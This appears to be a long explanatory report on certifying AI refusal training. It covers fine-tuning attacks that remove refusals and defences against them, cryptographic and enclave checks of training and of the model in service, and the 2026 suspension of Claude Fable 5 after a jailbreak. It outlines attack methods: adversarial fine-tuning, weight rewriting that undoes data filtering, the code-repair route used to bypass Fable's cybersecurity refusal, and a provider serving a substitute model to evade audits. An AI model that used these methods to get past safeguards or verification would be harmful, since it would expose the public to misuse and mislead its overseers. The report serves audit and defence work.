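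Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack once, used one set of harmful examples, and did not test TAR. They also cannot say whether VAA would have held on Zephyr if the attack had continued. But their main conclusion, that resistance at one training budget is not evidence of resistance at a larger one, does not depend on these details. They point to a useful check from earlier research on attacks on AI systems, in which a tester doubles the length of an attack to see whether it does any better. If the longer attack does better, the defence has only slowed the attacker down.

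### The newest defences

Defences published since May 2026 take different approaches. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) reports that harmful fine-tuning did not raise the attack success rate in any of six combinations of model and dataset. The models included Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B. Before release, the developer uses its own harmful samples to set a threshold on a quantity calculated from the model's internal numbers, so that the defence blocks all of those samples.

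The experiments kept the threshold fixed during the attack and the evaluation, but someone running a downloaded copy could change it, because they control the code as well as the weights. A certifier would therefore have to test attacks on the threshold before relying on this defence in an open-weight model.

Russinovich, of Microsoft, assumes that the attacker will succeed in removing refusals. His method trains a model to behave normally as released, but to give fluent answers with a critical error if someone removes its refusals. Seven of the eight models he tested met his criteria. After an attack, 51% to 90% of those seven models' answers to new hazardous requests had a flaw that would make the procedure fail, which was 27 to 84 percentage points more than for attacked models without the defence.

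The attacker cannot easily tell which answers are wrong, and checking them in a laboratory takes time and money, but they can ask the same question many times. Using 64 answers to each prompt, the researchers reconstructed a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of prompts with one model and 62.5% with another. Further training on information from another source also weakened the defence, cutting the share of fatally flawed answers in one model from 83% to 30%.

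Russinovich acknowledges that a false answer may be dangerous in itself. An audit found that 6.9% of the defended models' outputs might create an additional hazard, compared with 1.3% of naturally flawed outputs from undefended models. Someone who innocently downloaded a modified copy could also receive false answers stated confidently. The defence fails completely if a clean version of the same model is public, so it can protect only a first release.

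A refusal test would be the wrong way to assess this defence. After an attack, the model answers nearly everything, so it would score close to zero for refusal even if most of its answers were useless. The certifier would need experts to judge whether each answer was correct, and would then be certifying that the model's answers are unreliable, not that it refuses.

SafeHold, which Tian and colleagues published in November 2026, works only when a developer runs the fine-tuning for its customers. Before training starts, the developer chooses eight harmful requests and writes a standard refusal. At every step, the model learns from the customer's data and the developer adds two corrections. One keeps the model's first token on the eight requests close to what the original model would have written, and the other trains the model on the whole refusal.

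After 600 steps of training on only harmful examples, the attack success rate averaged 23% across five models with the defence, compared with 95% without it. The defended models also wrote working code more often than the undefended ones and refused only 2.7% of harmless requests. Models trained on only the first token of the refusal had an attack success rate of 62%, which fits the idea that refusals are fragile when they depend on the opening words alone.

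With SafeHold, the attack success rate fell from 36% after 300 training steps to 23% after 600, because the developer kept applying the corrections. In the runs by Zloczower and colleagues, by contrast, the attacker controlled every step after release. SafeHold was tested only on small open-weight models, mainly with one set of harmful examples. Tian and colleagues leave larger and closed models to future work. A hostile customer might also design training data to defeat the two corrections.

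Asif and Mohammadi Amiri's RefusalGuard, from May 2026, is another defence for supervised fine-tuning. It penalises changes along the refusal directions but lets the model learn in other directions. They report attack success rates close to those of the original models and competitive performance on the customers' tasks. An attacker fine-tuning a downloaded model would leave the penalty out.

### Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data

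Refusal is less important if a model never learned the dangerous information, such as how to enhance a pathogen. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports on models whose main training data was filtered to remove text on dual-use biology. These models knew little about the dangerous topics they were tested on but performed as well as unfiltered models on other tests. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of adversarial fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text, about 20 times the number of steps in most attacks on TAR.

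Filtering has drawbacks that refusal training does not. A developer has to filter the training data before the main training run, so filtering cannot protect a model that already exists. The same limit applies to *DETER* (2026), a newer method that aims to build tamper resistance into a model during its main training run. A model trained on filtered data may still be able to use dangerous information that someone pastes into a conversation or that it finds with a search tool. Filtering also suits biology better than cybersecurity, because defending a network takes largely the same knowledge as attacking one.

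A developer that filters its training data could show a certifier which documents it removed, but Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that such evidence cannot establish how long a model will resist retraining. The same model can be written down in many ways, with different weights but identical answers, and some of these versions learn faster than others. The researchers constructed a simple mathematical example that contains no information about the harmful task and still learns it in a single step.

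They then tested the argument on the 6.9-billion-parameter models from *Deep Ignorance*, fine-tuning them for 293 steps on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. The unfiltered model reached 68.9% accuracy on the questions it had trained on, and the filtered model reached 58.5%. When they rewrote the filtered model's weights in an equivalent form before fine-tuning, which took little compute and no extra data, it reached 69.3%. They conclude that filtering may provide little or no tamper resistance.

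That conclusion goes further than their results. On questions the models had not trained on, the rewritten filtered model scored 54.0% and the unfiltered one 60.0%, so rewriting reduced the original gap from about 15 points to 6. The experiment also used only three random seeds and a much shorter attack than the longest in *Deep Ignorance*. It still shows that an attacker can remove part of the apparent benefit with little effort, so a certifier needs to attack the filtered model as well as inspect the filter.

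### Assuming that the refusals are gone

Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tested how dangerous an attacker could make them through further training. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in two dangerous areas, biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they had it solve hacking challenges in a coding environment.

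Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was itself below OpenAI's "High" risk level in both areas. It added at most slightly to what other open-weight models could already do in biology. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

This test avoids the hardest problem with open-weight models because it does not depend on the refusals lasting. It fits the kind of model that Bowen and colleagues considered probably safe to release even with open weights, one with little dangerous ability. But its conclusion depends heavily on the comparison. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge. A developer whose next open-weight model was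 slightly better could no longer make the same argument.

Future attackers may have better training methods than OpenAI had in 2025. Because the developer cannot recall the weights once they are released, it would need to leave some safety margin for such improvements. OpenAI ran the tests itself. An independent certifier could repeat them, but would need the weights, plenty of computing power and staff who know how to bring out a model's full capabilities.

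Later guidance, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026), describes worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning as a necessary step before release. It also says developers should consider the many versions that others might make by fine-tuning a model, editing its weights, compressing it or merging it with another model. According to the framework, current off-the-shelf safeguards typically fail in at least some of these versions.

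### A durability claim with a budget

No test can establish that refusal survives all further training, because enough training can teach a model almost anything. A certifier could instead make a limited claim that refusal stays above a rate $r$ for every tested attack within a budget $B$:

$$R(a(\theta)) \ge r \quad \text{for every tested attack } a \text{ with } \operatorname{cost}(a) \le B$$

Here $\theta$ is the certified model's weights, $a(\theta)$ is the model after attack $a$, and $R$ is the share of dangerous requests that the attacked model still refuses. The certificate would have to specify the requests, the attacks and the number of random seeds the certifier used. It would also have to state the attack budget in terms a reader could compare with a real attacker's resources.

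The claim also needs to exclude attacks that destroy the model, because such attacks have not succeeded. The certifier could set a minimum level of general ability, $u$, and disregard any attacked model that falls below it. In the Qwen3-8B run, general ability fell from 0.455 to 0.255, so the verdict would depend on whether $u$ was above or below 0.255. The certifier should therefore set $u$ before running the attacks, and low enough that any model below it would be no use to a criminal.

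The rate $r$ should come from the worst result, which can be much lower than the average. SafeHold's average attack success rate of 23% suggests that a model gives a safe or useless response about 77% of the time. But on one of the three tests, its weakest model had an attack success rate of 45%. A certificate covering all five models could therefore set $r$ no higher than 55%, and only for attacks of up to 600 steps against the one main set of harmful examples tested.

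Rosati and colleagues define a similar certificate in terms of time. For a set of attacks $A$, let $\tau(a)$ be the number of steps that attack $a$ needs to succeed. The certificate gives a number of steps that is no higher than the fastest attack's:

$$\tau_A = \min_{a \in A} \tau(a)$$

Adding an attack to the set can lower this minimum but never raise it. If the fastest of ten attacks needs 5,000 steps and someone discovers an eleventh that needs 50, the minimum falls to 50. A budgeted certificate can therefore become outdated even if the model hasn't changed. It should state the date of the tests, and the certifier should repeat them when a better attack appears.

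This kind of claim suits a closed model well because the developer can set the budget by deciding which training methods customers can use, how much data they can upload and how many steps they can run. If it limits each customer to 5,000 steps and does not let them resume training from a copy they have already modified, a certifier can check those rules and attack the model up to that limit. The developer can also apply a defence like SafeHold at every step, test each customer's model before deploying it, and keep its classifiers running. This leaves open who should recertify the customer's modified model.

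The certifier would still have to try training the model on data that looks harmless, since a malicious customer would disguise an attack. The claim would also assume that nobody steals the weights. A thief would face none of the service's limits, just like someone who had downloaded an open-weight model.

An attacker with an open-weight model decides how much to spend on fine-tuning it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) warns that even if a model resists thousands of fine-tuning steps, an attacker might complete that many in minutes for tens of dollars. If 10,000 steps cost $50, someone with $5,000 can afford a million. If the price of computing halved every two years, the same money would buy eight times as many steps after six years, but the published weights would be no more resistant to fine-tuning.

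Once someone has removed a model's refusals and published the modified model, everyone else can download it for free. A certificate showing that the cheapest successful attack cost $20,000 would therefore be much more reassuring if every criminal had to spend that much than if one hobbyist could spend it on behalf of all of them.

Refusal only needs to survive further training up to a certain budget. Tamirisa and colleagues assume that an attacker will not spend a significant fraction of the model's original training cost, since the attacker could instead train a new model without safeguards. Published tests use far smaller budgets. Even the 300 million tokens of further training in *Deep Ignorance* are well under 1% of the text that such a model originally learns from.

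For an open-weight model, a certifier would do better to assume that the refusals will fail and certify how dangerous the model is without them. Certifying how long the refusals withstand retraining would resemble the American TL-15 rating for safes, which requires a safe's door to withstand 15 minutes of expert attack with common tools. That rating is useful because an alarm can bring a guard within 15 minutes. But nobody interrupts an attacker who is retraining a downloaded model at home, and the delay helps little once a comparable model without the defence is available, which may take only a few months.

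## Can an outsider verify the training and identify the model in service?

A certifier can attack a model for weeks and still not know how the developer trained it, or whether customers receive the version it tested. A developer that had seen the certifier's questions could train the model to refuse those questions and little else. After passing the test, it could switch customers to a cheaper version that refuses less often.

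### What an auditor can see

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four kinds of access:

| Access | What the auditor gets | Use in checking refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Replies to prompts the auditor chooses | Measuring how often the system refuses |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities of different words | Seeing how close the model came to answering |
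| White-box | The weights, the model's internal numbers and the ability to fine-tune it | Stronger attacks, and tests of whether refusals survive retraining |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and the developer's own test results | Checking what training the developer did |

Only outside-the-box access covers the training itself. Even an auditor with every weight could not reliably work out which examples produced them.

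A model's replies are even weaker evidence. Casper and colleagues point out that nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible prompts, and that a developer who knows the test can correct the model's replies to it without fixing the underlying flaw. An auditor with black-box access also cannot study a filter separately from the model behind it, which matters a lot for refusal training because the filter might be producing most of the refusals.

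An auditor still needs to see the model's replies, because training records show only what the developer did to the model. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit, because it shows how the system behaves in practice.

An auditor checking refusal training would want to see the training data, the reward rules, the logs and the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that developers save during training. The data would show which dangerous subjects the examples covered and whether they included the certifier's own questions. The reward rules, including the written policy and any reward model, would show what the developer treated as a good reply. The logs would show when the training ran and how much computing power it used.

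Checkpoints from before and after refusal training would let the auditor send the same dangerous requests to both versions of the model. If the earlier version answered 70 out of 100 and the later one answered 8, something the developer did in between taught the model to refuse.

Developers have good reason to guard these records, which contain trade secrets and many dangerous requests. Casper and colleagues suggest an interface that would let auditors run their own tools on a model without copying its weights. Auditors could also work at the developer's offices, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear sites.

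Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels, which differ greatly in how closely an auditor examines training. At the lowest level, which they estimate would cost $300,000 to $600,000, the auditor mostly accepts the developer's statements about training. At the second, for $1 million or more, the auditor sees samples of the logs and part of the training data. That should expose carelessness, but probably not a hidden training run or a sophisticated fraud. Cryptographic "proof of training" appears only at the third level, which they considered infeasible in January 2026 but possibly ready by early 2027 with enough investment.

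### Proof of training data

A dishonest developer could give an auditor convincing records of training that never happened. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way to catch such lies without repeating the whole training run. The method relies on hashes, which are short fingerprints of files. Changing even one character of a file produces a completely different hash.

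1. Before training, the developer hashes every training example, combines the hashes with a number of its choice, and hashes the result. This produces a "seed", which determines the model's random starting weights and the order of the examples.
2. The developer trains the model and saves checkpoints at regular intervals.
3. It gives the verifier a transcript containing the data, the code and settings, and the checkpoints.
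4. The verifier recalculates the seed and checks that the starting weights and the order of the data follow from it.
5. The verifier tests whether each checkpoint shows signs of training on the data that supposedly came just before it.
6. The verifier reruns any suspicious segments and compares the resulting weights with the saved ones.

The seed makes it hard to invent a training history for a finished model, because it keeps a forger from choosing starting weights or arranging the data so that the fake training ends at the right weights. If the forger changes one example, the order of all the others changes too, and the forger has to start again.

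The fifth step uses the fact that a model briefly memorises what it has just seen. Its "loss" on a piece of text measures how badly it predicts that text. For an example $d$ and a checkpoint with weights $W$, Choi and colleagues define memorisation as

$$M(d,W) = \bar{L}(W) - L(d,W)$$

where $L(d,W)$ is the loss on the example and $\bar{L}(W)$ is the average loss on text the developer kept out of training. If the average is 3.0 and the loss on the example is 2.7, memorisation is 0.3. On average, it peaked at the first checkpoint after the model trained on the example, and then faded.

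This pattern exposes several kinds of forgery. If a developer secretly trains one model and attaches its later checkpoints to the early checkpoints of an honest run, the weights jump suddenly at the join, and the later checkpoints show no memorization of the data from before it. The test can also flag segments where the developer skipped some of the data it claimed to use, which would most concern someone certifying refusal training.

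The new checks would take about 1.3% as much computing as the original training, not counting any reruns. Choi and colleagues tested them on small language models, the largest with 1 billion parameters.

Choi and colleagues do not claim that their method is secure against every forgery. It builds on *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), a scheme for showing that someone had done the work of training a model. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) described forged proofs that passed verification although they contained steps no honest training could have produced. Choi and colleagues designed their checks to stop the published attacks, but someone may find new ones.

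Two known gaps in the method are especially serious for refusal. The method can miss a small amount of undisclosed data, and ten harmful examples were enough to overcome GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. It also does not apply to reinforcement learning, because the developer cannot hash replies the model has not written yet. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), an earlier paper on verifying training, found no obvious way around this either. OpenAI's safe-completion method relies partly on reinforcement learning, so a verifier could not fully check it this way.

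### Rerunning the training exactly

Rerunning a model's training rarely reproduces its weights exactly. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and different chips add in different orders. A verifier therefore has to accept small differences, and a forger can hide changes among them.

In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) describe a model with 1.6 billion parameters whose initial training anyone can check, one step at a time, on several kinds of ordinary hardware. They fixed the order of every calculation, so an honest rerun produces identical weights. One person could not feasibly repeat the whole run, but many people could each check a few steps.

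Researchers at the company Gensyn published all the data from this initial training. A developer could hardly do the same with its refusal data, and the OPEN-1B audit does not cover refusal training.

*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) tested exact reruns on fine-tuning, which is closer to how developers teach refusal. The company training the model records a hash for every step and regularly saves a full checkpoint. When training ends, the company seals the records so that it can no longer change them. Only then does the auditor choose steps at random, rerun them from the nearest earlier checkpoint, and check that the results match the records exactly.

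In one trial, Xia and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model for 100 steps and planted two false reports and a skipped update. The auditor drew ten steps and found a false report on the eighth. The check took about 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the training. Making the training repeatable and recording it added 13% to 50% to its running time at this model size.

If $k$ of $N$ steps are false and the auditor picks $s$ steps at random, the chance of picking at least one false step is

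$$P = 1-\frac{\binom{N-k}{s}}{\binom{N}{s}}$$

An auditor who picks 10 of 200 steps has a 5% chance of finding a false step if there is only one, 23% of finding at least one if there are five, and 41% if there are ten. To have a 90% chance of finding at least one of five false steps, the auditor would have to pick 74. Rerunning from an earlier checkpoint also covers some neighbouring steps, which improves the odds.

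This method would work well against a developer that skipped refusal training and forged the records, because almost any step the auditor picked would be false. It would work much less well against a developer that slipped bad data into only two or three steps. If the developer openly recorded the bad data, those steps would reproduce exactly and pass. Xia and colleagues tested the method only on supervised fine-tuning. The auditor also needed the data, the checkpoints, and matching hardware and software.

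With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer wouldn't have to show the auditor the data. This is a mathematical proof that a computation was done correctly, and it reveals nothing else about the private inputs. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes how to prove each training step this way and combine the proofs into one.

The obstacle is the computing time that proofs require. An earlier system, Kaizen, took about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for a network with 10 million parameters. At that rate, 600 steps would take about six days, and frontier models are thousands of times larger.

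### Proof of training is not proof of effect

Suppose a developer proves beyond doubt that it trained a model on 50,000 refusal examples. The examples might all be about illegal drugs, or be so crude that rewording a request in any way would get around the training. To find either problem, someone would also have to examine the data and test the model.

For a certificate about misuse, tests of the finished model are more direct evidence than proof of how the developer made it. Training records are mainly useful for interpreting those tests, for example by showing that the developer trained on the test questions. A certifier with a limited budget would probably learn more by reading the refusal data and comparing checkpoints than by paying for exact reruns of the training.

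Reruns make more sense when the two sides deeply distrust each other, as rival governments might. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) includes partial reruns among its methods. It also suggests a rule that any model in large-scale use must have a declared training history, which would require a way to identify the model in use.

### Identifying the model

The simplest identifier is a hash of the weights. If the certifier records the hash of the model it tested, anyone with a copy of the weights can later check whether they match. This works well for an open-weight model, since users can hash the copy they download. Customers of a closed model never see the weights, so they have to rely on the developer or other evidence.

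Secure hardware can provide that evidence. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner should not be able to read or change. The hardware signs a statement identifying the software running inside, using a key that nobody should be able to extract. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses enclaves to let an auditor test a developer's model without the auditor seeing the weights or the developer seeing the test questions. The same technology can later confirm that a reply sent to a customer came from the tested model.

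Their prototype ran a compressed version of the small model Llama-3.1-8B in an enclave on Amazon's cloud. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU, and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12. A refusal test with 3,000 replies of 500 tokens each would cost only $87 in the enclave but take over nine days, compared with about two hours on the GPU.

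Most of the slowdown came from running the model on ordinary processors, because the enclaves could not use GPUs. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version with secure GPUs to cost perhaps five times as much as normal use. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried evaluations in secure GPU enclaves, but Brundage and colleagues report that, as of January 2026, they had done so only on small systems not in commercial use.

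Enclaves also require everyone to trust the hardware's maker, and researchers have found ways to attack some enclaves. Zero-knowledge proofs don't require that trust. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer first commits to a model's weights with a kind of cryptographic fingerprint. The auditor then chooses the test prompts, and the developer proves what score the committed weights achieve without revealing the weights.

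Liang and colleagues estimate that a proof for a 13-billion-parameter model and 512 tokens would take 131 seconds to generate and less than half a second to check. There would also be a one-time step of committing to the weights, which would take about two minutes per billion parameters. At 131 seconds each, proofs for 3,000 such tests would take one GPU four and a half days. These figures come from adding up the times for separate parts of the calculation, using artificial data, so a complete system might be slower.

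Newer proof methods are much faster, though the comparison is rough. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for an older method on a 7-billion-parameter model. Its own method takes a fraction of a second but relies on assumptions about model behavior as well as on cryptography. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), checking a proof is already quick, and producing it is the slow step.

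For refusal, the proof's limited coverage is a bigger problem than its speed. One safety check that Liang and colleagues suggest would measure how likely the model is to produce a refusal the auditor has written in advance. This check would not grade what the model actually writes, and some models begin with a refusal and then give harmful help anyway. The proof also applies to a version of the model with rounded weights, which may not behave exactly like the one in service.

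### Detecting a substitute from its replies

A certifier without secure hardware or proofs can look for signs of a substitute in the replies. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) treats this as a statistical test. The starting assumption, or null hypothesis, is that for every prompt $x$, the served model is as likely to give any reply $y$ as the certified model is:

$$H_0:\; P_{\text{served}}(y\mid x) = P_{\text{certified}}(y\mid x)$$

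If the certified model would be very unlikely to produce the replies, the certifier has reason to suspect a substitute, such as a smaller model or a fine-tuned version of the certified one.

*API-TAIL* (2026) presents a test that needs only the text of the replies. It measures how surprising each reply would be if the claimed model had written it. On 26 honest services, it raised a false alarm at most 6.9% of the time. When a provider secretly used another model for 10% of its replies, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings.

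Those results are good enough to justify an investigation, but not to withdraw a certificate. At a 6.9% false-alarm rate, weekly tests would give an honest developer about a 98% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. The certifier would also need the certified model's weights, or the developer's help, to calculate how surprising each reply was.

A dishonest provider could also try to recognise the certifier's queries. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a provider could answer unusual test prompts with the claimed model and everything else with a substitute. Certifiers should therefore send ordinary-looking prompts from ordinary customer accounts. But a model with weakened refusals might answer ordinary prompts almost exactly as the original does, so the certifier would also have to send some dangerous prompts, which are easier to recognise.

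### Identifying the whole system

API-TAIL is designed not to flag some changes that affect refusal. A provider may legitimately change the system prompt or the settings that control how random the replies are, so the test adjusts for such changes to avoid false alarms. But Claude Fable 5.1 responded safely to harmful requests less often without the claude.ai system prompt, and a test that correctly found the model unchanged would not detect that difference.

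A certificate for a deployed system therefore has to identify the weights, the classifiers and their blocking thresholds, the system prompt, the reasoning settings, and any rules that send requests to another model. If the developer treats some accounts differently, the certificate should specify which accounts it covers.

The developer could hash the complete list, but a system that changes every week would need a new hash every week. The certifier would have to decide in advance which changes require a new test. Raising a classifier's threshold would probably require one, but correcting a spelling mistake in the system prompt probably would not.

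### From a hash to a check in service

Suppose a developer wants a certificate for a chatbot and has enclaves powerful enough to run it. The process might go like this:

1. The developer hashes the weights, classifiers, system prompt and settings, and gives the certifier the combined hash. The certifier has to trust that the list is complete, since the developer might leave out a rule that sends some requests to a less careful model.
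2. The developer loads the encrypted system into an enclave, and the certifier loads 3,000 encrypted test requests and its grading software. The enclave checks the hashes, runs the test and finds six unsafe replies. Everyone has to trust the hardware's maker, the choice of questions and the accuracy of the grading. They also have to trust that the system did not recognise the test and behave differently.
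3. The hardware signs a report linking the system's hash, the test's hash and the result, and the certifier publishes it in a public log. Nobody can now alter the result unnoticed. But readers still have to trust the certifier's judgement that six failures in 3,000 are acceptable.
4. When a bank uses the chatbot, an enclave on the developer's server checks that the system's hash matches the one in the log, and signs each reply. The bank's software rejects any reply without a valid signature. The bank has to trust the hardware again, as well as its own software.

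If the developer could not run the full service in enclaves, the certifier would have to replace the fourth step with server inspections and regular tests for a substituted model. Customers would be trusting the developer not to recognise those tests or change the system between them.

Even if every signature is valid, the bank learns only about the replies it receives. The bank is not the customer most likely to ask for help with a weapon, and an attacker has no reason to reject an unsigned reply. The developer could serve the certified system to the bank and a less restricted one to somebody else. Anthropic openly provides less restricted systems to vetted organisations.

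To rule out an undisclosed service, the certifier would need to account for all the computing power the developer uses to run its models. Brundage and colleagues reserve detailed checks of that kind for their two highest assurance levels.

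## What should happen when a released model's refusals are bypassed?

Even if a certifier has identified every part of a system, somebody may find a way past its refusals after release. The certifier or the government then has to decide whether to take the model off the market, give the developer time to repair it, or leave it alone. The American government faced this decision in June 2026 and used export controls against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 three days after the model's release. According to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, this was the first government intervention that led to the suspension of general access to a model.

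### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It gave a small number of trusted organisations Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for defensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it doubled the number of staff working on safeguards in the month before launch. It also set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. This "safety margin" was meant to ensure that someone who got slightly past the classifiers would still reach only harmless or borderline work.

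The US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the release. None of them found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic still expected that somebody eventually would. It tried to ensure that only narrow jailbreaks would be easy to achieve, and kept customers' data for 30 days to investigate any that succeeded.

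Researchers at Amazon then got Fable to give cybersecurity help that it was supposed to withhold. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among the technology leaders who took concerns about Anthropic's models to senior officials that week, according to the Reuters report *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* in The Straits Times.

At 5:21pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a directive to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access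 to Fable 5* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison, who was running a script that sent Fable a message every minute, records losing access at 9:59pm.

Export controls were a poor way to deal with a jailbreak. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, an American criminal could have kept using the bypass while a Canadian safety researcher at Anthropic lost access to the model. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California told Reuters that the action was "not well thought-out".

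The government let Mythos 5 return to a limited group on 26 June. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the group included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable the next day.

### What the two sides disputed

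David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, gave the clearest official explanation of the export controls. According to *US Export Controls on Anthropic AI* (2026), he said that Anthropic had refused to fix a known jailbreak and that the controls were meant to make it do so. Officials also had a complaint that did not depend on the jailbreak. They accused Anthropic of releasing Fable before the government had set up a clearinghouse, planned in the June executive order, that could have approved the release, according to an Axios report relayed in The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*.

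Accounts of the negotiations differ. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* cites officials who said they spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily. A source familiar with Anthropic's position said the company suddenly got 90 minutes to remove it, with no warning of a national security threat. Both could be true if the officials spent a day discussing the bypass and set a deadline only at the end. Amazon said that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details.

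The fullest independent description of the bypass comes from Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security company Luta Security. *The Once And Future Fable #3*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes her as saying that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read Amazon's report. The researchers gave several models open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws planted in it. Fable refused to review the code for security problems, but agreed when they asked it to repair the code. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris concluded that this should never have led to export controls.

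Anthropic also called the bypass narrow. It reported that less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and Anthropic said that every model it tested could do the same, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, the bypass gave attackers nothing they could not already get elsewhere.

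Anthropic's case depends heavily on that comparison, which it ran itself. More than 100 security experts and technology executives similarly argued in an open letter that other models could find such flaws. They know the field well, but if Moussouris is right about who had read the report, the others were judging what Fable could do in general rather than checking Amazon's results.

Anthropic's account also changed slightly. On 12 June it described the findings as a small number of minor vulnerabilities that were already known. It first mentioned the exploit code on 30 June, and still called all of it routine defensive work. But in a July post, Anthropic listed exploit development as "high-risk dual use", a category it intends Fable's classifiers to block. Code that exploits a known flaw may be a harmless way to test a repair, as Moussouris's description suggests, but this output was still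 closer to what Anthropic wanted to prevent than its first statement implied.

Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the same method, but it was unclear what evidence they had. Anthropic replied that officials had never raised this with the company and that it blocks access from inside China. If a hostile group had used the method, that would have been a good reason to act quickly, though the group would have gained little if Opus 4.8 could do the same work.

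### A new classifier restored access

Anthropic fixed the bypass by training a better classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. In its account of the fix, Anthropic mentions no change to Fable's refusal training. A certificate of that training issued on 9 June would therefore have been as accurate after the fix as before it, and would not have helped officials decide whether to lift the controls.

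Requests that the new classifier blocks still go to Opus 4.8, an older model that Anthropic found could identify the same vulnerabilities. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards stop the request, the user may get much the same help.

The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Within days of Fable's return, some users complained that it was blocking basic biology questions and restricting more coding tasks. A developer under pressure to fix a bypass quickly can always block more requests, but much of the burden falls on its customers.

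The 99% figure comes from Anthropic and covers one technique, so it does not show how the classifier would handle a different bypass. Anthropic, the only source for CAISI's view, also reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If this is accurate, the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, would have to explain why a worldwide shutdown was justified when its own experts considered the safeguards so strong.

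Better independent evidence came on 29 July, when the nonprofit FAR.AI published a comparison of four leading models. FAR.AI combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,500 attacks on each model (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*, 2026). It counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one area, such as cybersecurity.

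| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Approximate cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | $58 |

These results support Anthropic's claim that Fable was unusually hard to jailbreak. However, FAR.AI published them after the repair, so they do not establish how strong the original safeguards were. FAR.AI also used a deliberately basic set of attacks, so an expert with a new idea might still succeed even though 1,500 combinations of old ideas failed.

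### Grading a bypass

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to say how serious the bypass was. In July Anthropic published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It asks four questions:

- **Capability gain:** how far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond the tools already available?
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack does it work for?
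- **Ease of weaponization:** how much effort and skill does it take to turn the jailbreak into a working attack?
- **Discoverability:** how easily can an attacker find or obtain the technique?

In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, released a very similar framework with slightly different names for the four measures. The framework scores each measure from 0 to 3, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

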